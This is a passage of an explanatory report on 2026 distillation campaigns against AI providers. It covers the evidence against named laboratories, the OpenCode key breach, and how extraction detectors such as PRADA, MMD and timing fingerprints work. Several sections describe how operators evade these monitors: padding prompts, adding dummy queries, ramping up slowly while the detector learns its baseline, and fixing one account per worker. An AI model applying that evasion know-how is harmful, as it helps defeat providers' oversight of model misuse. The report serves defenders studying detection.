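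Alibaba's accounts were much busier. At the peak, each sent an average of one request about every 100 seconds, day and night. No person keeps up that rate for 24 hours, but a business customer's software can, so a provider couldn't identify extraction from the request rate alone.

The averages also don't show how unevenly traffic was spread across accounts. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges in the February case. If there were fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the overall figure of 667. The DeepSeek and MiniMax accounts would then have averaged fewer than 600. Within one company's campaign, a few accounts might have carried most of the traffic while thousands were kept as replacements and barely used. None of the three providers has published the median or the number of requests from the busiest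 accounts.

Operators can keep each account's volume low, but they have more trouble hiding what the accounts have in common. In one example Anthropic describes, operators asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. A single request like that could be ordinary use, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Shared payment methods, synchronised timing and common network addresses can also connect accounts whose prompts look harmless.

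But these shared features may identify only the reseller. In one case, a single proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. A single account can also carry requests from several customers. Anthropic describes one that relayed tens of thousands of messages within days for more than a dozen of a reseller's customers, including a scientist drafting a grant application. If Anthropic had attributed all these messages to one user, it would have misjudged both the volume and the purpose of that user's activity.

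### Fraudulent accounts and stolen keys

The providers mostly describe these campaigns as using fraudulent accounts and proxies rather than stolen customer keys. Google says extractors use "legitimate API access". Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so it seems to come from ordinary households. When Anthropic banned that group, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one.

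The proxy networks are built to survive bans. Anthropic calls them "hydra clusters" because the operators replace each account they lose, and Just Security reports that replacements appeared within hours. The networks send requests through both Anthropic's API and cloud hosts, so no single company's ban stops all their traffic.

Anthropic's September report says that the proxy services that laboratories use often rely on stolen API keys belonging to legitimate companies or individuals, as well as fake identities and stolen credit cards. Anthropic had not mentioned stolen customer keys in February. The report does not say how many requests came through those keys, and its descriptions of the individual laboratories' campaigns refer to fraudulent accounts instead. Stolen keys may therefore have contributed to some of the totals, but the published figures don't show how much.

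NSA, CISA and the FBI say the accused companies also gained access by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, which cost less than paying for each request.

### What the US agencies allege

The American government's accusations became more specific during 2026. In April, a White House memo accused "foreign entities, principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation campaigns, Lawfare reported. China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Michael Kratsios, the White House official behind the memo, argued that the copied abilities might not last as providers got better at stopping distillation, Axios reported. In July, he accused Moonshot by name.

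The NSA, CISA and FBI then named six companies in their September advisory. They issued it on 8 September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models* (2026). The agencies accuse the six of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges:

| Company | When, according to the agencies | Models it allegedly copied from |
|---|---|---|
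| DeepSeek | Since at least late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude and GPT |

The advisory also contains warning signs for providers and advice to alter the answers that suspected copiers receive.

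The agencies' entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list dozens of models and abilities and describe what the agencies believe the companies copied. The entries don't give the number of accounts or requests for either company, or include records linking the requests to the companies, so readers can't check these claims from the entries alone.

Some details weaken the lists. Besides the conflicting dates for DeepSeek's R1, the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and run, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to use it. The MiniMax entry covers the company's use of Claude Code for its own software development, which would break Anthropic's regional rules but isn't distillation. These entries suggest that the agencies combined several kinds of use, some more serious than others, but they don't show that the main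 accusation is false.

The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered or paid for the campaigns. CyberScoop reported that the agencies consider distillation a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, but the passage it quotes refers to the companies' development strategy, which the government could know about without having adopted it as policy.

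China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory on 9 September. It said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet. The American agencies and Anthropic also accept that distillation is legitimate. They object to its use without permission and to the means of access, so the ministry's defence of the technique doesn't address the claim about thousands of false accounts.

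### Evidence against the named companies

Anthropic has described its evidence in the most detail. It cites network addresses and metadata from its own records, as well as reports from other companies that had in some cases seen the same operators on their platforms. It expresses high confidence in the results. The strongest evidence is the metadata that matched individual researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot, because a shared proxy would not explain those matches. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the accounts had such metadata. If only a few did, the rest of the total depends on how reliably Anthropic grouped the accounts.

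Grouping accounts by laboratory is difficult when laboratories use the same resellers. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second group had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so attributing the whole group to Alibaba would have overstated Alibaba's total. Anthropic evidently separated at least some of the traffic, but it hasn't published its method or margin of error.

Anthropic also makes claims about how the answers were used, such as that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on them. A provider can't normally tell this from request counts. Anthropic may have had better evidence, because Alibaba also used Claude to develop internal software for building its models, and those requests could have contained code or descriptions of the training work. Anthropic does not say whether it relied on them.

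Outsiders can test some of the other findings in the same report. For a network of deceptive dating apps, Anthropic lists web domains, a network address and app package names, which other security teams can compare with their own records. It gives no similar list for the distillation campaigns, so readers largely have to trust Anthropic's attribution. Publishing such a list could help the campaigns' operators avoid detection.

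OpenAI has disclosed even less. It says it can't tell whether everyone involved in the July activity belonged to one group, but attributes a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for this, and OpenAI told the publication's reporter that it would share nothing more "for security reasons". The attribution doesn't establish that Moonshot directed the activity, since it could describe an employee acting alone as well as a contractor acting on the company's instructions. CyberScoop's paraphrase, that the individuals were working on Moonshot's behalf, goes further than the wording in The Tribune's account.

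Moonshot denied in July that it created Kimi K3 through distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. That month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had copied from OpenAI. Moonshot's denial came more than two months before OpenAI's post, so it was not a response to that post. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment on the new accusation.

The denial and the accusation could both be true. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that OpenAI's models helped train K3, but gives K3's release date as 16 July. The spike in requests came eight days later, so only the low-volume activity of early July could have contributed to the released model, and only within about two weeks. Operators linked to Moonshot might still have been collecting material for a later version.

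The agencies' claim that Moonshot took significant data from Anthropic's Fable 5 for K3 has a similar problem. Anthropic says only one distillation case in its September report involved Fable or its Mythos-class models, and the only attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. Anthropic's account of Moonshot concerns Opus. Anthropic presents a selection of cases and may have left something out, and the agencies may have information that it has not published. But Anthropic runs Fable and should have the best records of who queried it, and its public account doesn't support the agencies' most prominent claim about K3.

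The accusations are more persuasive together than any one detail is alone. The advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI and Anthropic's report both name Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI. StepFun appears only in the advisory, and Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's report. OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot concern traffic on its own service, which Anthropic could not have recorded. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the agencies had reached their conclusions without relying on the companies' reports, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the laboratories they accuse.

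## How extraction is told apart from ordinary use

Whether a request counts as extraction depends on what the sender does with the answer, but a provider records nothing after the answer leaves its server. A student who wants a worked solution and a laboratory that wants training data can send the same request. Providers therefore look for patterns across many requests and judge which purpose best explains them.

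To detect extraction, the provider first uses records of past requests to build a baseline of normal use, either for one account or for customers in general. Software then compares new traffic with the baseline and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. Analysts look for other accounts that seem to belong to the same operator, and a person should review the evidence before the provider acts. An early mistake affects every later step, so if an extraction campaign was already running when the provider built its baseline, the provider will treat the campaign as normal use.

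### Signals in requests, accounts and groups

A single request rarely shows whether someone is extracting a model. The data-analyst prompt that Anthropic published looked suspicious only when it was repeated. Requests for the model's hidden reasoning suggest extraction more strongly, although teachers also ask for full working. Anthropic has built classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories, to find requests for hidden reasoning.

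A provider has more to compare when it looks at an account's behaviour over days or weeks. In their September 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for traffic on the scale of a large business. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists signs from the advisory that include round-the-clock use with no idle periods, business-scale traffic on a single subscription, and sudden changes in the metadata that identifies a user.

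The agencies also suggest comparing subscriptions with usage. One way is to price an account's usage at the provider's per-request rates. If a $200 monthly subscription covers usage that would cost $6,000 at those rates, a whole team may be sharing one login.

Operators can avoid some of these signs, but doing so makes extraction less efficient. An account that stays idle for eight hours a day to look like a person's loses a third of its working time, so the operator needs 50% more accounts to send the same traffic.

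Extraction is harder to disguise across a group of accounts, because an operator who needs useful answers will keep asking about a few valuable subjects however the requests are divided. Anthropic looks for large volumes of requests concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that would be especially useful for training. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists other signs from the advisory, such as similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on one topic.

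When an operator splits a campaign among three providers, each provider sees only part of the pattern. The agencies want model developers, cloud hosts and aggregators to compare network addresses, domains, query volumes and timing. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud hosts and authorities. But SecureWorld notes that competing laboratories have no established way to share information on the scale the agencies want, and that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would need.

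Almost every sign also has an innocent explanation:

| Level | Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One request | Asks for hidden reasoning | A teacher wants full working |
| One account | Use around the clock | Scheduled software or a coding agent |
| One account | Maximum use from the first day | A company has moved from another provider |
| One account | Business-scale traffic on one subscription | One developer runs several coding agents |
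| One account | Sudden change in identifying metadata | Travel, a new office or a software update |
| Group of accounts | Shared payment details | One company pays for several projects |
| Group of accounts | Variations on one prompt | Customers use the same popular template |
| Group of accounts | Coordinated timing | A company's gateway divides work among its keys |
| Several providers | The same addresses and topics at each | A company is comparing models |

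### Stolen keys and fraudulent accounts in the logs

A fraudulent account has little or no history, so the provider can only compare it with other new customers. Checks on identity, payment and early usage suit this case. A stolen key comes with the history of a real customer who has already passed these checks, so the checks will miss the thief. The thief may also get high usage limits that the customer has earned.

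The customer's history also makes a change easier to notice. Suppose a company's support software summarises customers' letters by sending short requests to one model from one cloud region. It sends about 10,000 requests a day, and the total usually stays within 500 of that. If a thief adds 5,000 requests, the increase will be ten times the usual variation. If the thief adds only 300, the total will look normal, but the provider may still notice that some requests come from another country, use a different model and ask for solutions to mathematics problems. A fraudulent account that has sent mathematics problems since it opened shows no such change.

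| | Fraudulent account | Stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| History | Little or none | A real customer's |
| Best comparison | Other new accounts | The same customer's past use |
| Checks on new accounts | May catch it | Miss it |
| Typical signs | Heavy use from the start, details shared with other accounts | A sudden change of place, model, volume or subject |
| Honest traffic | Usually none, unless a reseller's customers also use the account | The customer's own requests continue alongside the thief's |
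| Who may report it | Usually nobody | The key owner |

Honest customers also change how they use a model when they launch a product, move their servers or switch to a new one. Several changes at once are better evidence of theft than a single change, but a company that rebuilds its software may change its cloud region, model and prompts in the same week.

Spreading a campaign over many stolen keys weakens these signs. An operator with fraudulent accounts can also build a history of ordinary use by sending normal requests for a few weeks before starting extraction. In both cases, the provider may have to link the accounts before the pattern becomes clear.

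### What the key owner can see

Key owners know what their own programs should be doing, but the provider has to infer this. A company that runs only letter-summarising software can treat requests to any model the software doesn't use as suspicious. A provider with thousands of different customers can't apply such a strict rule to all of them.

Intruders in the cloud cases described earlier left several signs that a key owner could have set alerts for:

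- very small test calls, such as a request for a one-token answer or one that fails because its length limit is invalid
- the first use of a model or cloud region, or a model that someone has just enabled
- a new key or service account
- a change to the logging settings
- a sudden jump in tokens or cost

Because misuse often comes in short bursts, cost alerts need to track hourly spending. The Reddit user with the unconfirmed $82,314 bill normally spent about 25 cents an hour, and the reported charges averaged about $1,700 an hour. An alert set at ten times normal hourly spending would have gone off within the first minute if the cost figures were current. Billing figures can lag behind usage, so an alert on token counts may be faster.

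A company with a gateway can also compare the gateway's records with the provider's to detect a thief who bypasses the gateway. If the provider counts 130,000 requests on a key and the gateway forwarded only 100,000, something else sent the other 30,000. The cause may be an employee who copied the key into a test program, but the company should still find out.

Even a key owner who has kept the thief's prompts sees only the part of a campaign that used that key, so these alerts are better at revealing key misuse than at revealing extraction.

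### PRADA and the monitoring of single accounts

Researchers began working on extraction monitors well before the campaigns of 2026. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) describes a monitor that estimated how much of a model a user could reconstruct from the answers received so far. It could also combine several users' answers in case they were working together. Such an estimate makes sense for a simple model like the lender's in the earlier example, but it is much harder to make for a language model, because how much an answer helps the student model depends partly on what that model can already do.

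The best-known early detector is PRADA, released as a preprint in 2018 and published in 2019. It examines the distances between an account's successive queries. For images, distance measures how different two pictures are. PRADA's designers expected the distances between ordinary queries to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. PRADA checks the fit with the Shapiro-Wilk test, which gives a score close to 1 for a good fit and a lower score for a poor one, and raises an alarm when the score falls too low.

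PRADA works against attackers who start with a few real images and generate altered versions of them. The real and altered images produce different sets of distances, so together they fit the bell curve badly. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that PRADA is much less sensitive to attacks such as KnockoffNets, which query a model with natural images from another collection. The distances between those queries can be as regular as an honest user's.

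Attackers can also add dummy queries to restore the bell curve. *PRADA* (2018) estimates that this raises the number of queries by three to ten times. In one test on a traffic-sign model, 6,680 attack queries needed 41,160 dummies, or about six each. The extra queries would make a large campaign much more expensive, but attackers who use natural prompts don't need them.

Campaigns to extract language models make the method even less reliable by spreading natural prompts over many accounts. In some campaigns that providers reported, each account averaged only a few requests a day, which leaves too few distances between queries for a reliable test. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) concludes that PRADA and a similar detector, SEAT, are good at finding large numbers of structured queries but may fail against attackers who imitate ordinary use.

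### Looking for a campaign in mixed traffic

Newer detectors examine traffic from many accounts together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then compare a window of 1,500 new queries with windows of ordinary ones, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In simplified form:

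score = (average similarity within the new window) + (average similarity within the ordinary window) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both windows contain the same mix of subjects, all three averages might be 0.5, and the score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. A window with many mathematics problems might have an average similarity of 0.7 within itself but only 0.4 with the ordinary window. The score is then 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.4. The detector needs no examples of attacks, because it learns how much ordinary windows differ from one another and sets its threshold from that.

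The team tested the detector on 14 pairs of attack and ordinary queries. The attackers used medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The detector flagged 59% of windows when 5% of the queries came from an attacker, about 94% at 10%, and all of them at 25% or more. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary windows. An adapted version of PRADA flagged 19% of windows at the 5% level and had a false-alarm rate of 7.3%, but PRADA was designed for single accounts and images, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage.

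The low false-alarm rate assumes that customers' habits stay the same, because the ordinary test queries for each pair came from the same collection as the baseline. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested MMD on successive weeks of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of cases gave them in 11.6%.

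Ordinary users change topics from week to week, and many of them can act alike, as when a homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems. Khilar, an independent researcher, argues that a monitor can detect an extraction campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week.

Khilar's most reliable detector measures how the subjects of each account's requests differ from those of the previous four weeks, then looks for accounts that differ in the same direction. This helps against padding, where an operator mixes ordinary prompts with the useful ones. Suppose the share of mathematics questions in an account's requests is ten percentage points higher than usual. If half its requests become padding, the excess falls to about five points, but the account still leans towards mathematics. Because the detector compares only the direction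 of the difference, it still finds other accounts that lean the same way.

Khilar tested the finished detector on 17 weeks of conversations that had played no part in its design. The simulated campaigns used 50 accounts, which together sent about 1,640 queries a week:

| Detector and source | Simulated attack | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted PRADA (Liu and colleagues) | 5% of queries in a window | 19% of windows | 7.3% |
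| MMD (Liu and colleagues) | 5% of queries in a window | 59% of windows | 0.3% |
| MMD (Khilar, earlier weeks) | 50 accounts sending mathematics problems | 60% of weeks | 11.6% |
| Direction detector (Khilar) | 50 accounts sending mathematics problems | 100% of weeks | 1.9% |
| Direction detector (Khilar) | The same, with half the prompts as padding | 50% to 57% of weeks | 1.9% |

These figures are too optimistic for a large provider. The attacker's accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in Khilar's windows, whereas an attacker's 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. At 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. A campaign was also much harder to find if it grew slowly while the detector was learning its baseline, and detection of the unpadded campaign then fell from 98% of weeks to 32%.

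In Khilar's tests, campaigns that escaped every detector improved a small student model's mathematics at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. The best hidden campaigns lacked prompts that were both useful for training and typical of real users. Khilar used one small model and one set of mathematics problems, so a laboratory that hides its extraction might lose less of the improvement. A company that relays its own customers' requests has no shortage of such prompts. If the relayed traffic looks exactly like ordinary users' traffic, no detector that reads only prompts can tell the two apart.

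### Linking accounts by their timing

Khilar's prompt detectors usually found only part of a campaign. In early tests, 94% to 100% of the accounts in a flagged group belonged to the campaign, but the group contained only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. A provider can start from such a group and look for other accounts connected to it by payment details, network addresses or timing.

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses only the times when each request arrives and its answer ends. A distillation program often has several workers, each of which sends a request, waits for the answer and then sends another. The dispatcher, the part of the program that assigns requests to accounts, might move each worker to a new account for every request.

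Suppose eight workers share 40 accounts. No more than eight accounts can be busy at once, and whenever one becomes idle, another soon becomes active. Forty unrelated customers wouldn't take turns like this, so the number of them online would rise and fall much more. Khilar measures the difference with a ratio:

R = (variation in the total number of active requests) ÷ (sum of the variation in each account's active requests)

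Variation here means variance, a standard measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. For independent accounts, R is 1. If each worker is busy 80% of the time and chooses accounts at random, R is (1 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8/40), or about 0.2. The 40 accounts together have about a fifth of the variance that independent accounts would.

Khilar tested whether a provider that already knew 20% of a group's accounts could use timing to find the rest. The test system had 742 keys, each standing in for an account. With 20 minutes of data, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.95 for a group whose program chose accounts at random. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group ranks above a randomly chosen outsider, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

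Even 0.95 leaves many accounts to check, because on average 5% of outsiders rank above a typical member of the group. That is about 35 accounts in a system with 742, but about 50,000 in a system with a million. Timing is therefore more useful for choosing among accounts that already share other details than for searching a provider's whole customer base.

Some dispatchers are also harder to find than others. When the dispatcher rotated through the accounts in a fixed order, the AUC was only 0.72. In another test, it was 0.5, no better than chance, for agents that kept one account throughout each task. If every worker always uses its own account, its timing looks the same as an honest automated customer's, and no timing test can tell the two apart.

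The easiest group to link was a simulated legitimate company that divided its work among ten keys, which scored 1.00. Khilar also examined real traffic from Chutes, a service that hosts AI models, and found two groups of 46 and 56 accounts with nearly equal numbers of requests. Their timing suggests that each group shared a relay, but not that anyone used the answers for training.

### Why most alarms can be false

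Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when campaigns are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to a campaign. A detector catches 90% of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

true alarms = 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

false alarms = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged accounts, about 8%, belong to the campaign. Reviewing all the flagged accounts at 15 minutes each would take more than 2,700 hours.

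The provider could instead act only when a second signal of the same quality also flags the account. If the two signals are independent, 90% of the 900 true alarms would remain, or 810, along with 1% of the 9,990 false alarms, or about 100. About 89% of the flagged accounts would then belong to the campaign, and review would take about 230 hours. But the provider would miss 190 of the campaign's accounts instead of 100.

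Signals are rarely independent, because one innocent habit can set off several of them. A developer who leaves a coding agent running overnight may trigger one alarm for continuous use and another for heavy traffic on one subscription. If half of the 9,990 honest accounts trigger both alarms, 4,995 false alarms remain alongside the 810 true ones, and only 14% of the flagged accounts belong to the campaign.

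Combining different kinds of evidence, such as payment details and the content of prompts, helps more than combining two measures of volume. But even different kinds of evidence can be related. For example, a university department might pay for several accounts with one card and use all of them to test the same mathematics problems.

Anthropic's own figure for the false-positive rate of the classifier it uses against attempts to extract Claude's reasoning is much lower, at below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes the classifier as having two stages. The press reports don't specify whether the rate applies to accounts or to requests. If it applies to accounts, a classifier with a 0.1% rate would wrongly flag 999 honest accounts in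 the example, still slightly more than the 900 it caught. If it applies to requests, the total could be much higher, because an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests would have up to a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

### Coding agents, evaluators and batch jobs

Reviewers have to recognise several kinds of honest customer whose traffic resembles a distiller's. Coding agents work for hours without a break and send long series of related requests, many involving tool use, which distillers also want. Batch jobs apply the same instructions to thousands of documents, so their prompts are repetitive and may arrive at a steady rate all night.

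Evaluators, who measure what models can do, may be the hardest users to tell apart from distillers. They send large sets of difficult questions, often to several models, and may save every answer. In Khilar's early tests, when honest evaluators ran a set of school mathematics problems from three or ten accounts, one detector flagged them in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as it flagged distillation. The direction detector later flagged a ten-account evaluation in every test week.

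A reviewer can look for differences between evaluation and distillation that the detector didn't consider. An evaluator usually repeats a fixed set of questions whenever a new model appears, while a distiller benefits from a constant supply of new questions. The customer may also be a known company or university that can explain the work. These signs aren't conclusive, because a distiller can claim to be an evaluator and many companies do both kinds of work. SecureWorld warns that judgements based on behaviour can both flag legitimate users and miss extraction. Khilar recommends using alarms to decide which accounts to examine more closely, with human review before any enforcement.

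### The privacy cost of reading prompts

Detectors that examine the subjects of prompts have to process the prompts themselves, which can contain private letters, source code or medical questions. Software can do the first check without showing the text to an employee, but a reviewer may have to read the prompts behind an alarm, so reducing false alarms also protects privacy. In the example with one signal, reviewers would open 9,990 honest customers' accounts to find 900 in the campaign. With two independent signals, they would open about 100 honest customers' accounts.

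Baselines add to the privacy risk because the provider has to keep information about past use. Khilar's detectors need at least several weeks of this data. A provider could store numerical summaries and delete the prompts, but the summaries would still describe what customers ask about. Khilar also warns that combining all users' queries in one statistic can create side channels, which let outsiders learn indirectly about other people's queries.

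Timing tests need less information, but metadata can still identify people, as Anthropic's tracing of accounts to DeepSeek researchers suggests. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports a social-media user's observation that Anthropic had in effect said it could de-anonymise its users fairly easily. The same methods could identify an honest customer who had a good reason to stay anonymous. Sharing network addresses and usage patterns with other providers would increase that risk, since a false alarm at one company could lead others to suspect the customer.

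Key owners have a similar choice about their own logs. Recording prompts lets a company see what a thief asked for, but it also stores employees' prompts where an intruder may be able to read them. A company could instead record only times, models, token counts and costs, and start saving prompts once an alert goes off, but it would then have no record of the thief's earlier prompts.

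## The OpenCode breach and the claim of distillation with stolen keys

In October 2026, OpenCode said a breach exposing customers' API keys was connected to distillation. Anthropic had already said that laboratories' proxy services often rely on stolen keys, but it had not described a specific theft.

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that developers run on their own computers. Anomaly, the company that maintains it, also runs Console, an optional hosted gateway for teams. A team saves its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key in a Console workspace, and Console uses the key to call the provider for the team's members, who never see the key.

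### The intrusion of 16 October

An intruder reached an old OpenCode system on the night of 16 October, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). OpenCode told users in an email quoted by Infosecurity Magazine that it was already "in the process of decommissioning" the system, but retiring a system doesn't revoke the keys stored on it.

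OpenCode emailed the affected users on the morning of 17 October and told them to revoke their keys with each provider. These users made up 1.4% of Console users, and all had linked an outside provider. Later that day, the company posted on X that anyone who had not received the email was unaffected. Safeguard, a software security firm, still advised other Console users to review their keys, which was sensible because OpenCode had not explained how it worked out which users to warn.

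The number of people behind the 1.4% is unknown. Anomaly's chief executive claimed in July that OpenCode had about 13 million monthly users, and 1.4% of that would be 182,000. But Console is optional, so the number is probably much lower. By 19 October, OpenCode had also not said how many keys the old system held, how the intruder got in or when the access began, so key owners couldn't assume that charges from before 16 October were unrelated to the breach.

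The breach did not affect the open-source tool. Dax Raad, one of OpenCode's founders, said that keys added to the command-line and desktop programs stay on the developer's computer and "never come to us". A developer who had used only those programs had no key stored in Console.

The tool also had a separate flaw that month, which has since been patched. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In on Windows* (2026) reports that a malicious MCP server could run code on a developer's computer when the developer began signing in to the server. The patch would not protect a key that an intruder had copied from Console.

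### Charges, blocked keys and refunds

Several users reported charges for requests they had not made. The Hacker News collected these claims from other outlets, which had found them on X and Reddit:

| User | Provider | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Colin Parsons | OpenAI | $281 |
| Colin Parsons | Anthropic | $168 |
| Preston Zeller | Not given | $1,700 |
| A Reddit user | Anthropic | $400 |
| Another Reddit user | Google | About €200, after which the project was suspended |

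UA.News, summarising a TechCrunch report, says several users put their losses above $1,000. These figures do not give the average loss, because the people with the largest bills have the most reason to post about them. Some of the charges may also not have come from the breach, since a key saved in Console could have leaked from somewhere else. OpenCode said only that keys "may have been exposed" and had not confirmed that anyone copied or used them. However, several people reported unexplained charges at the same time as the breach of the store that held their keys, which is good evidence that someone did.

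Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they considered compromised. Blocking a key stops the thief without waiting for the owner to read an email, but it also stops the owner's programs until they have a new key. OpenAI said it was working with OpenCode to restore customers' access and return the credits used during the attack. OpenCode said reimbursement was continuing, though it is unclear whether the providers or OpenCode will pay for it.

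A spending limit set in Console could not have prevented these losses, because a thief with a copied key can bypass Console.

### What OpenCode claimed

In a post on 17 October, OpenCode described the breach as "related to a large-scale distillation attack". The company didn't name an attacker or explain the connection. "Related to" could mean that the intruder used the keys to collect training data, or that OpenCode believed the intruder also worked for a group known for distillation.

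Experts cited in TechCrunch's report objected that nobody had proven the keys were used for distillation. The public evidence supports only theft and unauthorised use.

OpenCode may have had better evidence than it published. It was working with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which could see requests that OpenCode couldn't, and one of them may have recognised a campaign. However, neither Infosecurity Magazine nor UA.News reports that any of the three confirmed the claim.

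The reported losses are small, but they don't rule out distillation. Suppose a distiller wants worked solutions to programming problems, and each request uses 1,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens. At the illustrative prices used earlier, $5 and $25 per million tokens, the cost is:

cost per solution = (1,000 × $0.000005) + (4,000 × $0.000025) = $0.105

Zeller's $1,700 would pay for about 16,000 solutions, and a million solutions would cost $105,000. If a distiller could charge an average of $500 to each key before its owner or provider stopped it, collecting a million would take 210 keys. The old system could have held that many, but a reseller could have run up the same charges on them.

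### Distillation, resale and opportunistic use

The thief might instead have resold access, as the LLM mixers do, or simply used the keys while they lasted. The requests themselves should differ in ways that the charges do not:

| Evidence | Distillation | Resale | Opportunistic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt repetition | One set of instructions with thousands of different problems | Little repetition between buyers | Little, apart from tests of the key |
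| Subject range | A few subjects useful for training | Very wide | Whatever interests one person or a small group |
| Models chosen | Mostly strong models, and the same ones across many keys | A mixture that follows buyers' preferences | A favourite model, or whatever the key allows |
| End users | One team's software, perhaps with many workers | Many unrelated people | One person or a few friends |
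| Timing | Steady or coordinated across keys | Rises and falls with buyers' days, with small checks that keys still work | Irregular, with long gaps |

Suppose the providers find 100,000 unexplained requests spread over 200 exposed keys. If 90,000 of the requests contain the same instructions followed by different programming problems, distillation is the best explanation. If the requests contain hundreds of unrelated conversations in several languages, someone was probably reselling access. If a lone opportunist was responsible, most of the requests would probably come through a handful of keys, because one person would have little use for 200.

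Repetitive prompts would not by themselves show distillation in this case. Coding tools usually attach the same long instructions to every request, so a reseller whose buyers all use one tool would also produce very repetitive prompts. An analyst should set those instructions aside and compare the tasks that follow. A reseller's buyers would be working on unrelated projects with different files and mistakes, while a distiller's tasks would look more like exercises from a collection.

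Counting the end users behind a proxy is harder. Many conversations running at once could come from many buyers or from one distillation program with many workers. Differences in language, writing style and subject are better evidence of separate people.

Timing is probably the weakest of the five. Once OpenCode told its users to revoke their keys, any thief had a reason to use the ones that still worked quickly. A burst of requests on 17 October would therefore fit all three explanations. Traffic from before the warning would be more informative, particularly if it continued steadily for days.

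The choice of models helps distinguish distillation from resale mainly when an analyst can compare requests across providers. Parsons reported charges from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that the thief used more than one of his keys. A distiller might send the same problems to both companies' models to compare the answers, whereas a reseller would send each buyer's request to the model that buyer had chosen. If the same problems reached both providers within minutes, that would be much stronger evidence of distillation than the two charges are.

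Opportunistic use can also grow until it looks like resale. According to Dark Reading, the person who scraped OpenAI keys in 2023 boasted of finding more than 1,000 that worked and gave hundreds of people free access. Those people's requests would have been as varied as those of a reseller's customers. An investigator could tell the two cases apart only from payment records or the messages offering access.

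A reseller can also save the answers for training, as Anthropic accuses MiniMax of doing. The requests would then look like resale, so the logs alone would wrongly seem to rule out distillation. A repetitive pattern across many keys would be good evidence for OpenCode's claim, but the absence of that pattern would be weaker evidence against the claim.

Resale has the most precedent of the three explanations in earlier thefts of keys. Google traced stolen keys to particular resale services, while nobody has published comparable evidence of a laboratory using a particular customer's key to collect training data. Raad's statement on 18 October that attackers had been "non stop trying to attack our systems" for 48 hours also counts against a casual opportunist. But a reseller who needs replacement keys would have as much reason to persist as a distiller, so the statement doesn't support OpenCode's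 claim of distillation over resale.

### The records that would decide it

No single company has all the records needed to choose between the explanations:

| Holder | Useful records | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | The old system's access logs, the list of exposed keys, and requests made through Console | Requests the thief sent directly to a provider |
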